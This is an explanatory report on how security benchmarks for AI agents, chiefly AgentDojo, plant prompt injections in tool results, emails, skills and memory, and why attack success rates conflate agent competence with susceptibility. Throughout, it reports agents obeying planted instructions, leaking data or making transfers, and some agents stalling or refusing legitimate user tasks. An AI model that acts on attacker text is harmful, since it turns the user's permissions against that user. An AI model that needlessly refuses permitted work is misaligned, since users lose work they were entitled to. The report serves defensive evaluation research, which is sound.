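# Separating agent competence from attack susceptibility in security benchmark scores

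## What a security benchmark for agents records

A security benchmark for AI agents is a collection of simulated jobs in which someone has tampered with the material the agent has to read. Researchers give the agent each job and publish the share of runs in which the attacker got what they wanted. A low share may mean that the agent disregards hostile instructions, or only that it was too weak at the job to find them or carry them out, and the published number can be the same in both cases.

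### Agents and prompt injection

A large language model by itself only turns text into more text. It becomes a tool-using agent when developers connect it to software functions, called tools, that search an inbox, add a calendar entry or make a bank transfer. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the cycle such an agent follows. The agent starts from the developer's standing instructions and the user's request, and it may look up reference documents and reason about a plan. The model then writes a tool call, giving the tool's name and the values to pass to it. The surrounding software executes the call and adds the result to the model's context, the text the model uses to produce its next step. The cycle repeats for as many calls as the task needs.

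The developer and the user are trusted, but a stranger may have written the email or web page that a tool returns. All of this text enters the same context. Markers separate the pieces, but the model processes them as one sequence, and nothing forces it to treat the stranger's text only as information. A prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker places in such text, hoping the agent will carry it out with the user's permissions.

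Whether a sentence counts as an injection depends on what the user asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document with an instruction to send the finished report to a certain address. That instruction is content if the user wants a summary, but a legitimate order if the user has told the agent to do what the document says. A benchmark therefore has to specify the user's task as well as the planted text.

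### How AgentDojo sets up and checks a run

Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *AgentDojo*, the benchmark that much of this research still relies on. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models from six providers on it, and *AutoDojo* (2026) built on it to test ten defences.

AgentDojo simulates four domains, each with its own tools and made-up data. Workspace (email, calendar and cloud drive) has 40 user tasks and 6 attacker goals. Slack has 21 tasks and 5 goals, travel booking has 20 and 7, and banking has 16 and 9. The benchmark pairs every user task with every attacker goal in the same domain, so the first version has 240 + 105 + 140 + 144 = 629 security test cases. In a typical Workspace case, the user wants a summary of one day's appointments, and the attacker wants a security code from the user's inbox sent to an outside address.

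Each user task comes with a reference list of the tool calls that solve it, and the attack code puts the hostile instruction into the results of those calls. An agent that makes the expected calls will see the instruction, but one that picks the wrong tool or gives up after the first error may not.

After each run, a piece of ordinary code checks the agent's answer and the changes in the simulated accounts, and records whether the agent completed the user's task. A second piece of code does the same for the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues avoided using a language model as judge because text that hijacks the agent might hijack the judge too. Each of the 97 user tasks can also run without an attack, which is called a clean run.

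From these yes-or-no results come three scores:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes in clean runs.
- Utility under attack is the share of attacked runs in which the agent completes the user's task.
- Attack success rate (ASR) is the share of attacked runs in which the attacker's goal is reached.

In 2024, GPT-4o's three scores were 69.0%, 50.1% and 47.7%. Debenedetti and colleagues define the second as solving the user's task "without any adversarial side effects", which, read literally, excludes runs where the attacker also succeeded. Inspect Evals' *AgentDojo*, the version that the UK AI Security Institute maintains, describes it simply as tasks solved with injections present. The choice of definition determines how much a reader can reconstruct from the published scores.

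A benchmark's results also depend on how it scores an agent that tries to carry out the attacker's goal but fails. AgentDojo mostly counts this as a failed attack. *Render Before Reading* (2026) explains that the strict check requires the agent to achieve the attacker's goal with the required arguments, so the paper's supplementary analysis adds a relaxed check that also counts attempts. In one travel case, the attacker wants the agent to book a hotel and leak personal data. GPT-4o often did one of the two, but the recorded attack success rate (ASR) was 0%. By contrast, in their own banking tests for *Simple Prompt Injection Attacks Can Leak Personal Data Observed by LLM Agents*, Alizadeh, Samei and colleagues (2025) counted an attack as successful if any sensitive item leaked, even when the agent withheld the password the attacker had asked for.

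Some checks record the wrong result. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a Slack goal whose check passes as soon as the agent calls a certain tool, even if a security policy blocks the call. AgentDojo's release notes, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of agentdojo*, describe a fix for the opposite error: one check sometimes failed even though the model had correctly carried out the attacker's goal.

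A model can have different AgentDojo scores on different versions of the benchmark. The UK version has 14 attacker goals in the Workspace suite instead of 6, and it runs the agent with different code. Inspect Evals reports an attack success rate of 31.4% for the same GPT-4o release that originally scored 47.7%, while the model's benign utility was almost unchanged (68.8% compared with 69.1%).

### Four ways an attacked run can end

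Two yes-or-no checks give four possible outcomes. None of them identifies its own cause.

| User's task | Attacker's goal | What the result leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Done | Reached | Whether the planted text caused the attacker's outcome, or the agent would have produced it anyway |
| Done | Not reached | Whether the agent read the text and ignored it, never met it, or tried to obey and botched it |
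| Not done | Reached | Whether the attack displaced the user's task, or the task was too hard for the agent in any case |
| Not done | Not reached | Whether the agent was too weak for either job, lost its way because of the planted text, or refused to go on |

The first row is the least ambiguous, and runs without an attack can resolve most of the ambiguity that remains. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), for instance, discards any deviation that also appears when nobody is attacking. Users are also least likely to notice this outcome, because they receive the work they requested.

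The second row is the desired outcome, and *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) scores it separately as the Secure Utility Rate. However, this rate does not distinguish attacks the agent resisted from attacks that failed through luck or the agent's clumsiness.

Clean runs also help interpret the third row, because if the agent fails the same task without an attack, the attack may not have caused the failure. In some benchmarks, runs land in this row because the attack is designed to make the task fail. *WeClawArena* (2026), which tests agents that negotiate on behalf of different users, includes attacks meant solely to make a deal or a vote collapse, so the attacker's success and the user's failure are nearly the same event.

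The fourth row, where neither the user's task nor the attacker's goal is completed, is the main problem, partly because it is so large. In *WeClawArena* it held 1,951 of 3,743 runs, against 640 with only the user's task done, 1,035 with only the attacker's goal reached and 117 with both. Either incompetence or excessive caution can produce this result. In *SkillHarm*, Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026) hid attacks in "skills", the packages of instructions and scripts that users install to help an agent with specialised work. Among the models they tested in their usual software, Claude Opus 4.7 refused suspicious content most often, and its success at the users' tasks fell from 61.4% to 47.6%. The researchers attribute the fall to those refusals, since an agent that rejects a poisoned skill may lose the useful parts along with the harmful ones.

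AgentDojo's headline scores do not include the size of the fourth row, but they can be used to set limits on it. Write *u* for utility under attack, *a* for ASR and *b* for the share of runs in which both goals were met. If *u* counts every run with the user's task done, the share with neither goal met is 1 − *u* − *a* + *b*. Since *b* cannot be smaller than zero or larger than *u* or *a*, this share lies between 1 − *u* − *a* and 1 − max(*u*, *a*). On the literal reading of the definition, it is exactly the lower limit. The table applies this to three of the models that Debenedetti and colleagues tested.

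| Model | Benign utility | Utility under attack | ASR | Neither goal met |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 66.6% | 52.5% | 11.3% | 36–48% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 36.1% | 34.2% | 12.2% | 54–66% |
| Command-R+ | 25.4% | 25.1% | 1.0% | 74–75% |

These models are long out of date, but their results are still instructive. Command-R+ has by far the lowest ASR of the three, but in about three quarters of its attacked runs neither the user nor the attacker succeeded. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Flash have ASRs within each other's margin of error (about 2.5 points either way), yet one solves nearly twice as many tasks as the other when there is no attack.

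### Two agents with the same ASR

These numbers depend on both the agent's competence and its susceptibility to attack. Competence is how well an agent completes tasks when nobody is attacking it. Susceptibility is how readily the agent acts on a hostile instruction after reading it, and resistance is the opposite of susceptibility.

Suppose agents A and B are each attacked in 1,000 runs, and the attacker succeeds in 100 runs against each, for an attack success rate of 10%. Agent A reads the planted text in all 1,000 runs and ignores it in 900. Agent B gets lost so often that it reads the text in only 200 runs, but it obeys in 100 of those. Once it has read a hostile instruction, B is therefore five times as likely to obey. Reading is only one of the steps in a successful attack; an agent might also read and obey the instruction but fail to complete the attacker's task. *Weighing the Envelope*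 (2026) makes the general criticism that a single attack success rate mixes up failures at different layers.

Real results include an example close to this pair. *INFUSE* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 40 command-line tasks, with and without attacks. GPT-5-Nano and Claude Haiku 4.5 both had an ASR of 8.4%, but in runs without attacks GPT-5-Nano passed 21% of the automatic task tests and Claude Haiku 4.5 passed 52.5%. The gap narrows to 65% against 75% when a language model judges whether the task was done, so the example depends somewhat on how success is measured. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the lowest ASR, 3.2%, but Nguyen and colleagues warn that this "should not be read as robustness" because a spending limit had cut its runs short.

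*SkillHarm* reports a starker case, in a setting where the harm appears only when a later session reuses the poisoned skill. Claude Opus 4.7 had an ASR of 9.4% in this setting, and 74% of its runs ended with neither goal met. Among the runs where it engaged with the poisoned file, the attack succeeded in 41.5%.

A low clean score does not prove that an agent's apparent resistance to attack is false. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 0% for a small model on AgentDojo's Workspace tasks. This looked like the result of a broken experiment or an incapable agent, but the logs showed that the planted text reached the model's context and the model simply answered the user's question. When asked directly, the model could achieve three of the six attacker goals. A weak agent may therefore really be ignoring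 attacks, at least on those tasks, but finding this out required reading individual runs.

ASR alone does not distinguish A from B, but which of them is more dangerous depends on the job. On tasks easy enough for B to reach the planted text every time, B would fall for half the attacks. Even A's record holds only for attacks like the ones it faced. Gong and colleagues tested a model trained specifically to resist prompt injection. On language tasks, its ASR was 3.2% for the usual kind of attack and 36.7% when the attacker asked for a wrong answer that closely resembled the right one. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a large public competition in which even the more robust models remained vulnerable to sustained attack.

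Defences raise the same difficulty, because a defence can stop an agent from obeying attackers by stopping it from doing much at all. *CT0* (2026) compared several guards on 32 AgentDojo tasks with two fixed attacks. One guard cut successful attacks from 16 in 64 to 4, but it also cut completed clean tasks from 23 in 32 to 13. Another allowed only 2 successful attacks in 64 and kept 22 of the 32 clean tasks. The two guards have similar ASRs, and only the clean runs show that the first achieved part of its protection, perhaps most of it, by preventing the agent from completing tasks. Wang and colleagues found that many defences do well on existing benchmarks by suppressing material from the environment, which agents need in more realistic tasks.

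Forecasts are affected most, because a benchmark measures today's agents and competence keeps rising. If the next version of agent B gets through every task but is just as susceptible to hostile instructions as before, its ASR rises from 10% to 50%. Agent A was already reading everything, so its ASR stays at 10%. Some published results hint at this effect. Debenedetti and colleagues observed in 2024 that more capable models tended to be easier to attack. *When Coding Agents Get Arms* (2026), which tested coding agents in control of physical equipment, reports that the overall ASR of GPT-6 Astra rose from 72% to 94% as its reasoning effort went from low to high.

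## Three steps between an attack and its success

A planted instruction causes harm only if the agent comes across it, starts acting on it and then succeeds in carrying it out. An attack can fail at any of these steps, and the attack success rate (ASR) does not show which.

### Events in a run and traits of an agent

Each step is an event that a researcher can look for in the record of a single run:

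- Exposure: the planted text reaches the agent, meaning that it enters the model's context.
- Adoption: an exposed agent starts to pursue the attacker's goal. Quoting the text or reasoning about it is not enough, a line that Nguyen and colleagues also drew for the model that judged their runs.
- Completion: an agent that has adopted the attacker's goal reaches it.

Competence and susceptibility are traits that show only over many runs, because a competent agent may fail a particular task and a susceptible agent may ignore a particular attack. Clean runs measure competence, but only runs in which the agent was exposed to an attack can measure susceptibility.

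A test case's task difficulty is how much competence the user's task demands. Its attack strength is how likely an agent of a given susceptibility is to adopt the attack. Attack strength is easy to confuse with the difficulty of the attacker's goal, which is how much competence the agent needs to achieve that goal after adopting the attack.

In *RedTeamCUA*, Liao, Jones and colleagues (2025) separated competence from susceptibility by recording attempts as well as successes. They tested agents that operate a desktop computer, and they wrapped every attacker's goal in the same kind of persuasive text. On a simulated web forum, GPT-4o attempted 95% of the goals that involved tampering with the user's system and achieved 90%. It attempted 88% of the goals that involved stealing files and achieved none, so it would have looked completely resistant to theft if only successes were counted. Stealing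 a file is harder because the agent has to find it, copy its contents and post them somewhere, while deleting one takes a single command.

An attacker's goal can also be impossible to carry out as written. *InjecAgent* (Zhan, Liang et al., 2024) used GPT-4 to draft attacker instructions, and about 30% of them lacked a detail that the tool required, such as the currency for a sale. An agent that obeyed would have had to stop and ask for the missing detail. The researchers added these details by hand because such failures had nothing to do with the agent's resilience to attack.

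Susceptibility is not simply the opposite of refusal either. None of the 19 models that Nguyen and colleagues tested explicitly refused in more than 1.0% of attacked runs, yet the average ASR was only 19.6%, so most attacks failed without an explicit refusal. Some refusals had nothing to do with resistance, because the agent stopped when it lacked a permission or the software had broken down. In other runs, the planted text contained an invented business rule that forbade the work, and the agent stopped because it believed the rule.

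### Attack success as a product

The probability that an attack succeeds is

P(exposed) × P(adopts, given exposure) × P(completes, given adoption).

Multiplying the three probabilities does not assume that the steps are independent, because each probability covers only the runs that got through the previous step. It does assume that no agent reaches the attacker's goal by accident, which can be checked using runs without an attack.

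Competence affects exposure, since an agent that cannot find the right file never sees what an attacker wrote in it. Where the attacker puts the text matters too. *Depth-Dependent Indirect Prompt Injection in Tool-Calling ReAct Agents* (2026) compared five positions in a sequence of tool calls. Between the first position and the third, each extra turn cut the odds of success by roughly two-thirds, and no attack succeeded at the fourth or fifth. Part of this decline is probably due to lack of exposure, because an agent that finishes after two calls never sees the result of a third.

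Competence also affects completion. Debenedetti and colleagues noticed that models with low utility often failed to carry out the attacker's goal correctly even when the injection had worked. Susceptibility and attack strength govern the middle step, which is whether the injection works.

Suppose a strong agent and a weak one each face the same 1,000 attacked runs:

| | Exposed | Adopts, given exposure | Completes, given adoption | ASR |
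|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong agent | 0.95 | 0.20 | 0.90 | 17.1% |
| Weak agent | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 12.0% |

The weak agent is three times as susceptible to hostile instructions, yet it has the better score. It attempts the attacker's task in 300 runs, against 190 for the strong agent, but fails to complete it in 180 of them, and ASR counts those 180 as if the agent had resisted. If the weak agent kept its own susceptibility but had the strong agent's competence, its ASR would be 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.90 = 51.3%.

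The three probabilities are averages over a particular set of tasks and attacks, so they are not fixed properties of the agent. This report later describes statistical models that replace them with traits of the agent and properties of the test case.

### Benchmarks that score the steps separately

Some benchmarks publish the counts needed to calculate the product. *MobileWorldSafety* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) planted instructions in 142 tasks on real Android apps and gave each run one of five labels. "Run Failed" means the agent was too weak to reach the planted text. "Executed" and "Partial" mean it carried out all or part of the attack. "Defended" means it resisted and finished the user's task, and "Stalled" means it resisted but did not finish.

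Liao and colleagues did something similar for 50 of their most dangerous cases. They started each agent at the beginning of the task and checked by hand where each attack ended. Dividing the published counts gives the following factors.

| Agent | Source | Exposed | Adopted, if exposed | Completed, if adopted | Attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | Chen and colleagues | 130/142 (92%) | 87/130 (67%) | 76/87 (87%) | 76/142 (54%) |
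| MAI-UI-8B | Chen and colleagues | 89/142 (63%) | 36/89 (40%) | 29/36 (81%) | 29/142 (20%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Liao and colleagues | 35/50 (70%) | 32/35 (91%) | 25/32 (78%) | 25/50 (50%) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Liao and colleagues | 50/50 (100%) | 25/50 (50%) | 25/25 (100%) | 25/50 (50%) |

The two Claude models have the same ASR for almost opposite reasons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet adopted the attacker's goal nearly every time it saw the attack text, but it often failed to reach the text or to complete the goal. Claude Opus 4.6 always reached the text and recognised the attack in half the cases, but whenever it adopted the goal, it completed it. These percentages are weak evidence about attacks in general because there were only fifty cases, which the researchers had picked because they had worked well on earlier agents.

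Competence explains part of the gap between the two Android agents. MAI-UI-8B, a small model built for operating phones, failed to reach the planted text in 53 tasks. When it did reach the text, it also adopted the attacker's goal less often, though those tasks may not be typical of the whole set. The adoption column here is the figure Chen and colleagues publish as ASR. It is a conditioned ASR, which excludes runs where the agent never reached the planted text.

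*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) instead fixes exposure in advance by sending web-browsing agents straight to the page that holds the planted text. Depending on the setup, agents began following the text in 16% to 86% of runs but reached the attacker's goal in only 0% to 17%. The paper's published abstract calls this "security by incompetence". Claude Opus 4.6's record in the table suggests that this protection did not last.

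Zhan and colleagues gave the model a tool result that already contained the instruction, and they scored data theft in two steps. GPT-4 fetched the private data in 32.7% of cases and sent it to the attacker in 97.7% of those cases. Claude 2 fetched the data in 26.5% of cases and sent it in 58.1% of those. It is unclear whether Claude 2 made more mistakes at the second step or was more inclined to abandon the theft. The completion rate is generally a weak measure of competence for this reason, because an agent can adopt a goal and then drop it.

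Completion also depends on the software around the model. Han (2026), in *Measuring LLM Agent Defenses by Layer*, sorts attacked runs into four classes according to what stopped the attack:

- Refusal: the model recognises the hostile request and declines it, or carries out only the harmless part.
- Partial delivery: the model begins the hostile work and then stops without any outside intervention.
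- Interception: the model does everything the attacker asked, but a safeguard in the surrounding software, such as a list of permitted commands, blocks the result.
- Penetration: the attacker obtains the data.

Han tells these steps apart by recording the traffic between the agent's software and the model at a relay that neither the agent nor the attacker controls. A defender can then see whether to work on the model or on the permissions.

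A follow-up, *The Envelope Layer* (Han, 2026), applied the scheme to 1,200 runs in which one agent sent another a malicious request. Refusals made up 50.8%, partial deliveries 1.4%, interceptions 19.5% and penetrations 28.3%. The request went directly to the target, so exposure was practically certain. The target did not refuse in about 49% of runs, and 58% of those ended in penetration. A safeguard intercepted nearly all the others, so in this experiment the completion rate reflects permissions far more than skill.

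The classes are imprecise. Han concedes that partial delivery and interception are easily confused, and two of the 17 partial deliveries were actually login failures at the model provider. The refusal class also includes agents that did only the harmless part of the job, whether or not they noticed anything wrong.

Attacks can also do a good deal of harm even when the penetration rate is low. In one condition of *Weighing the Envelope*, where the user's job required the malicious tool, a warning label sharply reduced penetration, but 76.1% of runs still leaked sensitive data locally. *Hidden in Memory* (2026), which studied attempts to plant false memories in an agent, describes a similar partial success, "accepted but not stored", in which the agent repeated the attacker's claim as a fact about the user but saved nothing. These runs usually count as failed attacks, even though the agent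 accepted the claim.

### When the user's task fails

The product describes only the attacker's goal. The user's task has to be measured separately, because an attack can make it fail without achieving the attacker's goal. A task that fails under attack may also have failed for another reason, as *SIR* (2026) notes of its own tests on computer-use agents.

The natural measure is the difference between an agent's success on clean runs and its success on attacked runs of the same tasks. In Nguyen and colleagues' results, attacks rarely achieved their goals against GPT-5-Nano or Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the same ASR of 8.4%, but they did a lot of damage to Claude Haiku 4.5's performance on the user's tasks. Its success rate, as scored by a judge model, fell from 75.0% to 52.6% under attack, while GPT-5-Nano's fell from 65.0% to 63.3%. The clean figures come from only 40 tasks per model, but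 a 22-point drop is hard to explain by chance alone.

Researchers also have to match the two outcomes run by run. If the attack succeeds in half the runs and the user's task succeeds in half, both could succeed in anywhere from 0% to 50% of runs. *MMSkillRisk* (2026) therefore counts the cases in which both happened rather than multiplying the averages. In the two settings that Ning and colleagues tested, the user's task also succeeded in 48.1% and 37.9% of successful attacks.

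### Hard cases

The adoption rate can partly reflect competence when an agent is too weak to understand what the attacker wants. For example, an agent that garbles everything it reads is exposed when the planted text enters its context, but it never adopts the attacker's goal. It would score as perfectly resistant, although it would garble its own user's instructions just as badly. One check is to give the agent the attacker's goal as an ordinary request. If the agent cannot follow that request, its failure to follow the planted version is not evidence of resistance.

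Competence may also affect attack results among more capable agents. When Chen and colleagues switched on step-by-step reasoning in Gemini-3-Flash, stalled runs fell from 12 to 5 and partly executed attacks rose from 4 to 16. They suggest that a model with more room to reason may try to reconcile a suspicious instruction with the user's task instead of giving up.

Competence here means what an agent completes, not what it could complete if it tried, so an agent that refuses every task has none. Its susceptibility is unknown because it never opens an email, which leaves no exposed runs from which to calculate an adoption rate. Its ASR of 0% is therefore not evidence that it resists attacks. *Render Before Reading* describes a milder case. Under its default instructions, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of 0%, but the logs showed that it often put off financial actions whose details were incomplete.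 For the main experiments, the researchers told the model that it had enough information to act.

Completing both goals counts as adoption, because the definition doesn't require the agent to abandon the user's task. This outcome is common. In tests of a specially trained model, *SecPO* (2026) found that the user's task also succeeded in 75 of the 140 attacks that still worked. Nguyen and colleagues report that GPT-5 often mistook planted instructions for legitimate preliminary steps in the user's task and carried out both.

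An agent that notices the attack and stops work has resisted it, because it was exposed and did not adopt the attacker's goal, even though the user got nothing. Stopping lowers the agent's utility under attack but not its competence, which is measured on clean runs. Chen and colleagues saw this when they added a safety warning to Qwen3.5's instructions. The adoption rate fell from 51.6% to 37.0%, but stalled runs rose from 2 to 20, and the number of tasks finished safely rose only from 58 to 60.

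Halting has to be judged differently if the attacker wanted the work to stop. An agent that halts because it believes a planted error message has adopted the attacker's goal, but from the outside it may look just like one that halted out of caution. Evaluators can tell the two apart only from the reasoning or actions before the halt.

### Is obeying the wrong person a lack of competence?

The hardest case is an agent that is trying to help its user but adopts the attacker's goal because it cannot tell the attacker's instructions from the user's.

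Failing to recognise an attack can reasonably be called incompetence. Understanding a document includes understanding who wrote it and what authority the writer has. An office assistant who paid a bill because an unsigned note said to would seem bad at the job, not disloyal. The errors researchers find in the logs often look like this. *ASPI* (2026), which studied agents that ask clarifying questions, used judge models to label the failures. The judges often chose "confused" or "persuaded", meaning that the agent treated the planted content as relevant or necessary to its task. Recognition can also improve from one model to the next, as skills do. Liao and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 identified the attack in 3 of 46 cases and Claude Opus 4.6 in 25 of 50, although they also credit the newer model with more advanced defences.

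The opposing argument is that clean runs do not measure this ability, whatever it is. In Nguyen and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 completed 92.5% of its clean tasks, close to the top of the table, yet attacks on it still succeeded 26.3% of the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* gives a structural reason. A database language has a grammar that lets software separate commands from data, but ordinary language has no such grammar, and models learn to follow instructions wherever they appear. If that is right, an agent could become much better at its work without improving in this ability.

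An agent may serve an outsider without looking incompetent. In *Who Is Your Agent Serving?*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) let a seller plant generic instructions in the material about its own product. The agent stayed on task, used only permissions it already had and could recommend the product based on true facts. In one of three environments, the share of simulated users who accepted the seller's product rose by an average of 77.4 percentage points.

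The second argument is stronger for measurement. Competence is defined by runs without an attack, which contain no hostile instruction for the agent to misattribute, so the mistake has to count towards susceptibility. Susceptibility is therefore a rate of behaviour rather than a motive, and it may well partly reflect the agent's skill at working out who is speaking.

Han's follow-up experiment gives a rough idea of how much of the problem is missing information. When the incoming message had no label, the attack got past refusal in 84 of 100 runs with OpenClaw and 74 of 100 with Claude Code, two kinds of agent software. A label stating only that the message came through the channel between agents reduced these counts to 69 and 42. A stronger label, which also identified the sender as another agent and called the message untrusted, reduced them to 28 and 13. Knowing the route helped, but most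 of the agents that obeyed without a label still obeyed with the weaker one. Some may not have realized that a message from that channel was not from their user. Others may have known this but not treated it as a reason to hold back, and better reading alone would not fix that.

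## Counting only the trials that test susceptibility

If the planted text never reaches the agent, the run provides no evidence about susceptibility, but it still lowers the plain attack success rate (ASR) and makes the agent look more resistant. Researchers can leave such runs out of the calculation or redesign the benchmark so that fewer of them occur. Both methods need only counting and division. However, when runs are left out, a strong agent and a weak one lose different runs, so their scores may no longer describe the same test.

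### An audit of one benchmark

Sometimes the benchmark, not the agent, prevents an attack from arriving. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) audits a prompt injection benchmark and the software that runs it, and reports four defects that each produced a believable but wrong number.

The first defect was that the software never delivered 39 of the 43 attacks. It inserted the planted text only if a free-text field describing where the text should go matched one of four fixed phrases. If the wording differed, the software inserted nothing and gave no error message, but it still ran the case and counted it as an attacked run. This would normally lower the ASR, since an absent attack cannot succeed, but in this benchmark the agents repeatedly faced one crude default attack instead.

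The benchmark also scored attacks incorrectly. It recorded a success whenever the agent used a tool the attacker wanted it to use, whatever values the agent passed. Many user tasks needed the same tool, typically the one for database queries, so an agent could ignore the attack, do its job and still count as compromised. Shaw scored 258 recorded runs by tool name alone, then again requiring the values to match the attacker's goal. The ASR fell from 21.7% (56 runs) to 1.2% (3 runs).

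A third defect inflated the benchmark's false-rejection rate, which was supposed to measure how often a defence blocks legitimate work. All the test cases shared a handful of files and emails and a single database table, so many user tasks failed because a file did not exist. The benchmark counted these failures as false rejections, along with those of models that could not call tools at all. The error was visible because agents with no defence, which cannot reject anything, had a high false-rejection rate. Separating out the failures that no defence could have caused lowered the rate in Shaw's own runs from 10.3% to 6.7%.

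Finally, the benchmark saved only overall percentages and no record of each run, so nobody could have found the other three defects from the results. The significance tests used counts reconstructed from rounded percentages.

Shaw then built a corrected benchmark and tested Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model whose ASR fell from a reported 62.8% to 0%. The model opened the material with the planted text in 41 of 43 attacked runs and completed the user's part of the job in 72%, so it usually encountered the attacks and was able to do the work. But these two figures are less directly comparable than the 21.7% and 1.2%, which came from identical runs. The old figure came mostly from one crude attack and the new one from 43 subtler attacks, so the fall reflects a change of attacks as well as better scoring. Shaw therefore does not conclude that the model is safe. Even on the new attacks, 0 out of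 43 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%.

The corrected software will not start if it cannot place the planted text, if the user's task never requires the agent to read that place, if the attacker's goal can never register as achieved, or if the user's task is impossible. It also screens each model with ten trivial tool-use tasks. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B failed all ten, so Shaw reports its security as "unmeasurable" rather than as a low ASR. Gemma 4 12B passed all ten, although the audited benchmark had made it look incapable of using tools. A competence screen can therefore go wrong in the same way as a security test.

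One audit cannot show how common these defects are, but a milder version of the scoring problem affects a widely used benchmark. Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks* that Agent Security Bench counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the harmful tool, even if the agent also refuses. Between 5% and 28% of the recorded successes included a refusal. When they counted only successes without a refusal, GPT-5-mini's ASR fell from 47.6% to 36.7%. The stricter rule is not always better, because a single call to a dangerous tool may do all the damage.

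### Edits that change the task

Even when planted text reaches the agent, the trial is a bad test if inserting the text changed what the user asked for. Suppose a user wants an agent to pay an invoice to company A, and an attacker adds a note to the invoice telling the agent to pay company B. The right payee is still A, so an agent that pays B has obeyed the attacker. Suppose instead that the test software changes the invoice's official payee from A to B. An agent that pays B is then doing the task correctly, but a scorer that checks only where the money went will record a successful attack.

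Shahriyar, Barton and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as the Same Task?*, propose to catch such cases with an executable task contract, a specification of the task that software can check. Before any agent runs, the contract applies four tests to each edited case:

- The case is well formed, with no required field missing.
- The edit is of a kind that the evaluator allows, such as adding text to the note field and nowhere else.
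- The task is the same: the protected facts (the amount), the protected relations (which payee the invoice names) and the definition of completion have not changed.
- The agent can still complete the original task by at least one approved route.

A case that passes all four is valid, however the agent behaves on it.

To measure how much this matters, Shahriyar and colleagues wrote 64 test tasks about email, payments, calendars and access control. Each task came with ten hostile notes, which were valid attacks, and two substitutions of a key fact, which were deliberately invalid. The tests also included harmless edits and some broken cases. Four open models with seven or eight billion parameters ran everything under two sets of instructions, for 14,336 runs in total. The researchers then scored the same stored runs under different rules for validity, so any difference in the scores came only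 from the rules.

One of these rules, from research on adversarial text, accepts an edit if the result stays similar to the original. Software measures the similarity by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar for similar texts. Under one version of this rule, at least one attack succeeded against Mistral 7B on each of the 64 tasks. When the researchers also required the cases to satisfy the contract, the count fell to 26. On the other 38 tasks, every recorded success came from a substituted fact.

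The similarity rule fails because swapping one payee for another can change a text less than adding a note does. The rule let the substitutions through and excluded 367 of the 640 valid hostile notes. With the contract alone, Mistral's count was 48 of 64. That is a better estimate of how it handled these attacks than 26, the count when the contract was applied to a sample already damaged by the similarity rule.

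Counting tasks can also hide the error altogether. A task counts as attacked if any of its attacks works, so the count rises with the number of attacks and soon reaches its maximum. Qwen2.5 scored 64 out of 64 with and without the contract. Under another similarity measure, its successful runs fell from 334 of 578 to 206 of 450 once the contract excluded the substitutions, but its task count did not change.

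An easier check would be to replay a saved solution on the edited case and see if it still works. Shahriyar and colleagues tried this on 96 constructed cases, 64 of them valid. The saved solution worked on only 32 of the valid cases. In the other 32, the edit had closed or renamed the usual route but left an approved alternative open. The saved solution also worked on 16 cases where the edit had changed the definition of success.

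Contracts have their own weakness, because someone has to decide what defines the task. In another set of 192 cases, a contract that accepted only the main route allowed 64, and one that also accepted the backup route allowed 80. Contracts are also much easier to write for an invoice than for an open-ended request such as planning a holiday. Still, the problem also occurs outside invented examples. In AgentDojo's Slack domain, the benchmark can insert text into a channel's identifier, and changing the identifier changes which channel the agent's later tool calls refer to.

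### Two conditioned attack success rates

After removing invalid cases, a researcher still has to deal with valid attacks that the agent never encountered. Shahriyar and colleagues ran four models on 36 AgentDojo tasks, with 2,592 attacked runs. The planted text appeared in the tool results in only 1,089 of them, or 42%. Competence also varied widely. Depending on the model and its instructions, agents completed between 2 and 6 of the 12 clean tasks in banking, 0 and 7 of 12 in Workspace, and 1 and 11 of 12 in Slack.

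A conditioned ASR leaves out the runs or tasks that do not meet a stated condition. One version keeps only tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking it. For each task *i*, let *U*ᵢ be 1 if the agent completes the clean task and 0 otherwise, and let *a*ᵢ be 1 if at least one valid attack on that task succeeds. Then

ASR given clean success = Σ *U*ᵢ*a*ᵢ / Σ *U*ᵢ.

In the controlled study, Mistral completed 54 of the 64 clean tasks, and attacks succeeded on 40 of those 54 (74.1%). Across all 64, attacks succeeded on 48 (75.0%). The other three models completed every clean task, so their rates are the same either way.

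Conditioning barely changed Mistral's score either, because attackers succeeded on eight of the ten tasks that Mistral failed with no attack present. Failing the user's task did not protect it, probably because the test software fetched the first record on the agent's behalf, so the planted text reached the agent even when it could not do the task.

The other version keeps only runs in which the agent was exposed. For each attacked run *r*, let *E*ᵣ be 1 if the planted text entered the model's context, and let *H*ᵣ be 1 if the attacker's goal was reached. Then

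ASR given exposure = Σ *E*ᵣ*H*ᵣ / Σ *E*ᵣ.

The published counts for the AgentDojo runs give a lower limit on the ASR given exposure. The agent achieved both the user's goal and the attacker's in 186 attacked runs. The attacker's goal was never achieved in 576 runs without a hostile instruction, so accidental successes are probably rare. If the agent was exposed in all 186 runs, the ASR given exposure was at least 186/1,089, or 17%, compared with at least 7% over all attacked runs. Both rates may be higher, because the 186 exclude runs where only the attacker succeeded.

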